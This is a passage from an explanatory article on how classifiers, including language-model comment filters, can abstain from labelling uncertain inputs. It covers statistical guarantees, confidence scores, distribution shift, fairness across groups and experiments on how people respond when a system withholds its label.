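If 60% of comments get both labels and none get an empty set, the mistakes, which make up 5% of all comments, all fall among the other 40%, so the selective error is 5/40, or 12.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used conflicting formulas for this error rate. When the same labelled examples are used for all later predictions, even the closest formula is only approximately right, and only if there are many of them.

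With fewer than 19 labelled comments, the method also can't rule out either label, because a new comment can't be among the strangest 5% even if it is stranger than all of them. Every set of possible labels would then contain both, and the filter would never choose between them.

Researchers have extended conformal methods to other kinds of error, but many versions assume that a stricter setting never increases the error. Selective error can increase under a stricter setting, as it does for the ten comments. The tests in *Learn then Test* don't rely on that assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee for selective classification from how much the chosen cut-off changes when the labelled data change slightly.

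### Guarantees for a whole batch

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for labelling a fixed set of items. An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. An expert then labels a random sample of the items. The software uses these expert labels to estimate how many mistakes would remain at each possible uncertainty cut-off, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks a cut-off that keeps the mistakes within the target. The expert labels every item above the cut-off, and the rest keep the model's labels.

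With a target of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the labels in the finished dataset are wrong. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the items arose, because the method treats them as fixed and only the choice of which ones the expert labels is random. It does depend on the expert being right. If the uncertainty scores are poor, the expert has to label more items, but the guarantee still holds. Searching through many cut-offs requires no correction here, because the number of remaining mistakes can only grow as the model labels more items.

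Candès and colleagues tested the method with labels and stated confidence from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. They compared the method with keeping every label whose stated confidence was above 90%.

| Task | Error if GPT-4o labels everything | Simple rule: share kept | Simple rule: error in whole dataset | New method: share kept | New method: error in whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
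| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 62.5% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 50.4% | 7.1% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

The error reported for the new method is the level that 95% of its 1,000 test runs stayed within. The new method met the 5% target on all three tasks, while the simple rule missed it on two. The simple rule's selective error, which is its error divided by the share of labels it kept, was between 14% and 17%, so GPT-4o was wrong about one time in seven or six when it stated more than 90% confidence.

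The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, including the items the expert labelled. On the global-warming task, the model labelled only 28% of the headlines, so up to 18% of its labels (5/28) could have been wrong without exceeding the limit.

A moderator would need a much stricter target than 5%, because a filter that leaves up every comment on this forum already meets that target. The guarantee also covers only the batch the expert sampled from, so next month's comments would need a new sample.

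### Confidence from a language model

A moderator who classifies comments with a prompt can get a confidence score in several ways. The moderator can ask the model for one in the prompt, either as a percentage or in words such as "very confident". The software can run the same prompt several times and count how often the answer is the same. It can also read token probabilities, which the model calculates for each possible next piece of text, and compare the probability of "abusive" with that of "acceptable".

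*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared these methods on five text-classification datasets, using 11 freely downloadable models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives averages for nine of the models. The middle column is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

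| Source of the score | Correct label scores higher | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.57 | 25 points |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.64 | 15 points |
| Confidence stated as a percentage | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Probability that the model calls its own answer true | 0.74 | 23 points |
| Token probabilities of the labels | 0.76 | 22 points |

Token probabilities were much better at separating right labels from wrong ones, while confidence stated in words was closest to the actual accuracy. A moderator who applies Chow's rule directly needs scores that are close to true probabilities. If the moderator sets the cut-off from labelled comments instead, the scores mainly need to rank wrong labels below right ones, so token probabilities are the better choice if the service provides them. Asking for confidence made little difference to the accuracy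 of the labels.

Cook and Song turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and used only one prompt for each combination of method and dataset. Their models are also smaller than the strongest now available, and the stronger models' stated confidence may be more informative.

Many people would take the simpler approach of adding "unclear" to the permitted labels. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar design, called an integrated rejector, in which one model both classifies and abstains. The moderator gets a single combination of coverage and selective error and can change it only by rewording the prompt, which may also change how the model assigns the other labels. With a numerical score, the moderator can move the cut-off without changing the prompt.

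No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether an added "unclear" label catches a classifier's mistakes better than a cut-off on its scores. The moderator can treat "unclear" as an abstention and test the remaining labels as usual, with the same target of 59 labels without a mistake.

### A cut-off chosen on the wrong comments

All the guarantees for future comments require the labelled comments to come from the same source as the new ones. Suppose the filter labels 90% of easy comments and gets 1% of those wrong, but labels 40% of hard comments and gets 25% of those wrong. In a validation set with 10% hard comments, coverage is 85% and selective error is 2.1%, but on a forum with 40% hard comments, coverage falls to 70% and selective error rises to 6.5%.

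A moderator with a 5% target would wrongly approve this cut-off. Abstention reduces the damage, because the filter skips most of the hard comments. It also lets the moderator spot a problem without labelling any comments by hand. The filter labels 70% of the forum's comments instead of 85%, which suggests that the mix is different.

As with accuracy, the surest fix is to draw a fresh random sample from the forum. Candès and colleagues include this step in their method by sampling from the items that need labels.

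### When prevalence changes

A filter can meet its target for selective error and still remove many harmless comments. Suppose the filter labels 70% of comments correctly, labels 2% wrongly and abstains on 28%, and that these rates are the same for abusive and acceptable comments. Its selective error is 2/72, or 2.8%, whatever the share of abuse. In a balanced set, 97% of the comments it flags are abusive.

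On the forum's 10,000 comments, the filter correctly flags 350 of the 500 abusive ones and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. This means 65% of its flags are right, up from 32% for the original filter, but more than a third of the comments it removes are still harmless. It would also leave 2,800 comments for the moderator to read.

The scores at which the filter should abstain also depend on prevalence. Suppose the moderator has adjusted the filter's scores so that they are true probabilities of abuse in the balanced set. To convert a score to the forum's 5% prevalence, the moderator divides the odds of abuse by 19, because the forum has 19 acceptable comments for every abusive one. The table shows the converted probabilities.

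| Probability of abuse in the balanced set | Probability of abuse on the forum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 99.4% | 90% |

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, then under Chow's rule, the filter should abstain when the probability of abuse is between 10% and 90%. On the forum, those probabilities correspond to balanced-set scores of 68% and 99.4%. If a moderator kept the cut-offs at scores of 10% and 90%, the filter would remove some comments that are only 32% likely to be abusive. It would also send the moderator comments that score 50%, though these are 95% likely to be acceptable.

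*A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) automates this kind of correction. Its method estimates the new share of each class from unlabelled data, adjusts the probabilities to match, and abstains where that should most improve the user's chosen measure, such as recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The moderator would not have to label any new comments, but would need enough labelled examples to turn the original scores into probabilities.

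Like other estimates of prevalence from unlabelled data, the correction assumes that only the proportion of each class has changed. If an election brought new kinds of insult, the correction could make the scores worse.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous if the classifier can't tell which of the known classes it belongs to. "Nice work, genius" could be friendly or hostile, and people might also disagree about which. An input is novel if it is very different from anything in the training data.

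A confidence cut-off works mainly for ambiguous inputs. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) gives the example of a program that classifies tumours as malignant or benign from two measurements, by drawing a line between the two groups of training examples. A tumour near the line is ambiguous and gets a low confidence score. But a tumour with measurements unlike any in the training data may lie far from the line even though it fits neither group. A typical classifier would then be very confident in its label, because its score reflects how much better one class fits than the other.

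The slang insult in the list of ten comments has the same problem. It contains none of the words that usually signal abuse, so the filter labels it acceptable with a score of 0.96. If half the forum started using that slang, coverage might not fall, and the moderator would get no warning from it.

The two problems also need different remedies. More training examples can make an unfamiliar input familiar, but they may not help with an ambiguous one if the classifier lacks the necessary information, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain. To classify "nice work, genius", for example, the filter probably needs the comment being replied to.

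Developers can add a separate novelty detector that checks whether an input resembles the training data before the classifier runs. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Such a detector works with any classifier, and people can easily understand why it rejects an input. But it doesn't use information about the classifier's mistakes, so it can't catch errors on inputs that resemble the training data.

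Gogulapati's experiment gives some idea of that weakness. One of its scores measured how far an image was from typical images of its predicted class. By this measure, a wrong label looked more suspicious than a correct one 82% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary confidence. Adding distance to the confidence scores lowered their result to 88%. But all the images were of the familiar kind, so the experiment doesn't show how well distance would pick out unfamiliar ones.

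Conformal prediction can also miss unfamiliar inputs. If the measure of strangeness depends only on the filter's confidence, the slang insult will look like an ordinary acceptable comment. To catch it, the software would need a measure that compares the text itself with earlier comments.

### The cotton-pest app

Both problems arose when cotton farmers in India used an app described in *A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment* (White, Madaan and colleagues, 2022). Farmers empty a pheromone trap onto a sheet of paper and photograph the insects, and the app counts the pests and recommends what to do. The app is a counting program, not a classifier, but its developers, like the moderator, had to judge whether a small set of examples was good enough.

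No suitable public dataset existed, so the developers spent the season before the 2019 launch collecting photos. The set was small and had very little variety. The developers told users to put the insects on plain white paper and fill the frame with the paper, which was easy to enforce while there were few users. In later seasons, people sent photos of bikes and whole cotton fields. Others put the insects on plastic tarpaulins or dirty paper. Some photos showed no pests, and some were too poor to tell whether there were any.

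When White and colleagues trained the program only on earlier seasons, its counting error on new photos increased from one season to the next. Adding photos from the current season always reduced the error, but the developers could not get those photos before the season began. They also could not easily train a program to recognise unsuitable photos, because the people labelling the photos disagreed about the borderline ones.

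Their solution uses scores that the program already produces. It draws a box around each suspected pest and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The rejection rule has two steps:

1. Ignore every box whose score is below a first cut-off.
2. Find the median score of the remaining boxes, and accept the photo only if the median is above a second cut-off.

If the app rejects a photo, the farmer gets no recommendation, but the developers keep the photo for future training. White and colleagues chose the first cut-off to minimise the counting error on validation photos from earlier seasons. They chose the second to maximise the chance that an accepted photo has a smaller error than a rejected one. In another version, they also tried to keep the number of rejected photos low.

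They then tested the rule on photos from the following season, which is more realistic than testing on a random split of old photos. With the first cut-off set as described, every version of the rule gave a lower counting error than accepting all photos. Versions that rejected more photos generally did better.

White and colleagues also calculated what a perfect rule could achieve. In the main 2020 season, discarding the 10% of photos with the largest errors would have reduced the average error by almost 66%. No real rule could do this, because identifying those photos requires already having the correct counts.

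The rule is still a confidence cut-off, so it would accept a strange photo if the program were confident about the boxes it drew. White and colleagues had not yet examined which photos the rule rejected, so their results don't show how many of the bikes were among them. The researchers also don't explain what happens when no boxes remain and there is no median to calculate. It is useful for a farmer to know that a trap is empty, and an app that doesn't distinguish an empty trap from a bad photo would withhold that result.

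### Unequal effects on different groups

Letting a classifier withhold labels can raise its average accuracy while leaving its accuracy for some groups unchanged or lower. In a 2021 study described by Stanford AI Lab, Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including recognising toxic comments. They chose tasks on which classifiers often learn a misleading shortcut.

One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a classifier can do well by detecting the drain. It then misses untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Letting the classifier abstain improved its average accuracy but did little for those patients.

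Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five tasks. Accuracy for the worst-off group fell on a task about hair colour. On the X-rays, the toxic comments and a bird-recognition task, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and it never gained more than ten points until coverage was too low for reliable results. On the fifth task, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, it improved slowly.

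The researchers also showed mathematically that, for many common patterns of confidence scores, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the classifier is right at least half the time on that group before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise. The reason is easier to see if each label gets a number whose size is the classifier's confidence, positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains whenever the number is between −1 and 1.

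| | Group A (average 1) | Group B (average −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% |
| Coverage with abstention | 52% | 33% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 96% | 32% |

In group B, the classifier's most confident labels are mostly wrong, so withholding the uncertain ones lowers the accuracy of the rest. The gap between the groups grows from 44 to 64 points. If group B is small, average accuracy still rises, and the moderator sees only an improvement.

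On a forum, group B could be harmless comments in a dialect that the filter misclassifies as abuse. A guarantee on overall selective error does not protect the people who write these comments, because the filter can meet a 5% target while getting most of their comments wrong. The study used classifiers trained on fixed datasets, so the size of the effect may differ for a language model with a written prompt.

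The most promising remedy the researchers found was to start with a classifier that is equally accurate for every group. They trained such classifiers with group DRO, which minimises the error for the worst-performing group. Abstention then helped the groups at roughly the same rate. But group DRO requires developers to know the relevant groups in advance and mark the group of every training example. A moderator who writes a prompt does no training, so they cannot use this method.

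The moderator can still measure selective error separately for a group that seems at risk. To support a 5% limit for that group, the moderator needs 59 of its comments that the filter labelled, all of them correctly. If the group writes 5% of the forum's comments and the filter labels 60% of the group's comments, a random sample would need nearly 2,000 comments to include that many. If the moderator has a reliable way to find the group's comments, sampling only from those would take about 98.

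## What people do when a classifier withholds a label

Suppose the filter is unsure about the comment "nice work, genius", and its score falls below the cut-off. Abstention is then meant to protect the moderator in four steps:

1. The software hides the filter's doubtful label.
2. The moderator sees the comment with a notice that the filter has no answer.
3. The moderator reads the comment and decides alone.
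4. If the hidden label was wrong, it can't sway the decision.

Withholding a label prevents even a moderator who trusts the filter too much from following it. This helps only if the filter withholds the labels it would get wrong and the moderator decides better without them. The moderator must also treat a missing label as no information, keep checking the remaining labels, and have time to read the unlabeled comments.

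A short formula shows when hiding labels helps. Let q be the share of hidden labels that would have been right. Seeing a right label raises a person's accuracy by g points, and seeing a wrong one lowers it by l points. Hiding them raises accuracy if (1 − q) × l > q × g, which is the same as:

q < l / (l + g)

### Ambiguous phrases about jackets and laptops

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, measured both the gain and the loss. Their participants decided whether 30 phrases described a jacket or a laptop, with help from an assistant whose answers the researchers had scripted. The phrases came from a larger collection that 30 other people had already labelled. The researchers chose 20 that everyone had labelled correctly and the ten with the most "don't know" answers, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

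The researchers excluded 12 people who failed attention checks, leaving 108 participants. Each participant used one of three versions of the assistant, which all labeled the 20 clear phrases correctly and differed only on the 10 ambiguous ones.

| Assistant's label for ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on them | Said the labels had not influenced them | Rated competence (out of 7) | Rated trustworthiness (out of 7) |
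|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 47% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | Not reported | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 56% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

People did 27 points better with no label than with a wrong one. They did seven points better with a right label than with none, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). If both differences are accurate, hiding labels helps whenever fewer than 27/34, or 79%, of them would have been right. With about 36 people in each group, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 60% to almost 100%. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a mixture of right and wrong labels, but nobody saw such a mixture on the ambiguous phrases.

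About half of the people who saw labels for these phrases said the labels had not influenced them. In the wrong-label group, 56% said this. If all of them were correct, and would otherwise have done as well as the people who saw no labels, they would have averaged 69%. The others would then have had to average about 8% to bring the group's average down to 42%. That split would give the scores a standard deviation of at least 30 points, but the actual figure was 21. Some people were probably influenced without noticing, so asking moderators whether a filter sways them is a poor test.

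The assistant had an unrealistic advantage because it abstained on exactly the right phrases and labelled all the others correctly. A real filter will abstain on some comments it could have labelled correctly and mislabel others with high confidence, such as the slang insult. Papenmeier and colleagues planned to study how people react when a system abstains on clear cases.

People's ratings of the assistants did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that the ratings were equal. Based on the published figures, abstaining could have lowered perceived competence by about 0.7 points or raised it by about 0.35. The ratings were also a poor measure of how well the assistants had helped people, since the one that gave wrong labels scored as well as the one that gave right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists trust as a subjective measure,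 separate from measures of what people do, such as how often they accept a wrong answer.

### Telling people that the classifier has abstained

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what to tell people when a classifier abstains. They showed 198 people photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. They chose 80 photographs on which a real classifier had abstained, selecting them so that its answers would have been right for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

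| | Classifier's answer hidden | Classifier's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the classifier had abstained | 61.9% | About 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | About 56.5% |

The table shows the participants' accuracy. (The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper.) People did best when they knew that the classifier had abstained but didn't see its answer. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They didn't record how long people took, so this explanation is untested.

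When people didn't know about the abstention, seeing a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points and seeing a right one raised it by 5.1. Given these effects, hiding the answers would raise accuracy if fewer than 63% of them were right.

With the earlier cut-off, the moderator's filter withholds 28% of its labels and correctly labels 70% of all comments instead of 90%. So 20/28, or 71%, of the withheld labels would have been right, which is between the break-even points from the two experiments. The jacket-and-laptop figures suggest that the moderator would do better without these labels, but the Serengeti figures suggest that showing them would help slightly, unless a notice that the filter had abstained made the moderator more careful.

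Hiding a classifier's wrong answer doesn't give people the knowledge to find the right one. Participants who didn't see the classifier's answer were right 66% of the time on photographs it would have got right, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, on those it would have got wrong. A moderator who doesn't know the forum's slang would gain little from deciding alone.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and ignored how far these overlapped with their own information, according to the working paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to both.

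Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other data or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the classifier had abstained, but otherwise responded slightly differently to the messages.

### When a missing label looks like a "no"

Researchers often estimate the benefit of letting a classifier abstain by combining its confident answers with decisions people made without any AI. This assumes that people who know a classifier has abstained will decide as if it didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

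Each clinician read nine cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Everyone worked without AI on the first three cases. On the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI prediction for every condition, while 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong. The table covers only decisions about the conditions whose predictions were withheld from the second group.

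| | Accuracy | Treated when the condition was absent | Not treated when the condition was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Accuracy recovered only five of the 12 points it had lost. The remaining seven-point loss was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatment was.

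The clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm they understood that a missing prediction could mean the patient either had the condition or didn't. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't. The conditions for which they did see predictions may also have come to mind more easily. A comment filter could cause the same problem if it shows a moderator labels for spam and threats but withholds the one for harassment.

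The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Neither can easily explain why missed treatments were as common with withheld predictions as with wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by two points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason for the gap.

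On the forum, the filter would withhold labels for 2,800 comments, about 140 of them abusive. If the moderator's miss rate rose by 11 points, as the clinicians' did, about 15 more of those abusive comments would stay up.

### Showing something instead of nothing

Software can show the classifier's label with a warning instead of withholding it. People may need the warning when inputs are unfamiliar. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, cites a finding by Chiang and Yin that people relied on a model more for unfamiliar inputs, where it did worse.

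In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would adjust the predictions more for outliers, meaning cases unlike the training data. But people who saw both ordinary cases and outliers adjusted the two by amounts that were too similar. Their answers were about two and a half times as far from the best possible prediction as those of people who saw only one kind of case.

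A warning on outliers reduced this distance by 35% on average. An endorsement on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. A similar warning might help with the slang insult, which a confidence cut-off misses. But the experiments involved numbers, not labels. The software also had access to the range of the training data, while a moderator who writes a prompt doesn't know what text the language model was trained on.

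Another option is to show probabilities. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles along with answers from an AI that was right on six out of ten. The 20 people who also saw the AI's probability for each option were right 60.5% of the time, not significantly more often than people who saw only its answer. The probabilities didn't help on law-school logic questions either.

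Cohen and colleagues then calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. The improvement came entirely because people could overrule fewer correct answers. The share of correct AI answers that were kept rose from 76% to 95%, while the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected fell from 37.5% to 31%. People had seen the AI's answer and probabilities for every puzzle, so this doesn't test abstention.

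A classifier can also offer a set of possible labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared sets that grow when the model is less certain with sets that always contain three labels. The tasks were recognising objects, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments and classifying names in sentences. People were more accurate with the variable-size sets on all three tasks, even though both kinds of set were about equally likely to contain the right label.

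Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that the benefit of prediction sets depended on the image. Their 600 participants chose from 1,000 possible labels. On difficult but familiar kinds of image, people were right 74% of the time with small sets, 53% with large sets, and 56% when they saw only the model's top answer. On easy images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, people did worse with sets (80%) than with a single answer (90%). On difficult images altered in the same way, sets gave the best results.

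Prediction sets are of little use in a filter with two labels, since a set containing both "abusive" and "acceptable" rules nothing out. They could be more useful for sorting comments by which rule each one breaks. Even then, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a set by itself doesn't indicate which of its labels is more likely.

Language models can express doubt in words or decline to answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who looked up information relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person. It also cites studies in which people found chatbots' safety refusals frustrating. The moderator might react differently to a filter that withholds a label because it has no confident answer, rather than for safety reasons.

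### Trust in the labels that remain

A moderator might assume that any label the filter gives must be right. An experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues provides some evidence on how abstention affects people's response to later advice. In it, 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions, choosing an option before seeing any advice from a language model. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions, which the researchers chose at random.

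Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest switched to the recommended option on 38% of decisions with constant advice and 53% with abstention. The others switched on 73% with constant advice and 68% with abstention, a difference that could be due to chance.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from accepting advice less often over time. When their first decision was wrong, experts with and without abstention accepted the AI's advice about equally often before the first abstention. Later, those who always received advice accepted it 41% of the time, compared with 67% for those whose AI had abstained. Experts also reported less mental effort with abstention, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about two percentage points of the increase in acceptance. Abstention did not significantly affect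 their confidence in the AI's recommendations.

The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. If a filter makes mistakes, accepting more of its labels could mean that moderators follow good labels more often, or that they check less carefully and miss more mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to include wrong labels among those the filter still gives and count how many of these errors people catch. None of the abstention experiments above reports such a count.

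The moderator could reasonably check somewhat less, because the cut-off reduces the filter's wrong labels from 1,000 to 200. But 190 of those 200 are harmless comments among the 540 the filter flags. At the rate in Kulesza's study, 55 messages in ten minutes, the moderator could check all 540 flags in about 100 minutes. Skipping that check because the filter "only answers when it's sure" would leave the 190 harmless comments wrongly removed.

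### Who reads the withheld comments

At the same rate, the 2,800 withheld comments would take about eight and a half hours to read, and probably longer because they are the difficult ones. Until someone reads them, the software has to leave them up or hide them. Leaving them up exposes people to about 140 abusive comments, while hiding them holds back about 2,660 harmless ones.

Bondi and colleagues estimated that if the classifier in their camera project abstained on 1% of images, people would have to review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure assumes ten seconds for every image, but the researchers put an easy image at one second, which would reduce the total without the classifier to about 33 hours. The saving is still large, but these are estimates, not measurements of working time.

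The tasks in these experiments were also short. Papenmeier's participants made decisions about ten ambiguous phrases, and the clinicians saw three cases in which the prediction was withheld. Bondi's participants labelled 80 difficult photographs in 20 to 30 minutes. A volunteer facing thousands of comments that the classifier left unlabelled could become tired or careless, and these experiments were too short to show how soon that would happen.

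The moderator could also lower the cut-off to reduce the work. Suppose a lower cut-off halves the number of withheld comments, and the filter is right on 80% of the 1,400 additional comments it labels. The moderator saves more than four hours, but the number of wrong labels rises from 200 to 480. The moderator would notice the saved time at once but would find the extra mistakes only by checking labels. In the abstention experiments above, the researchers decided when the system would abstain, so the results don't show whether frequent abstention leads people to lower a cut-off.
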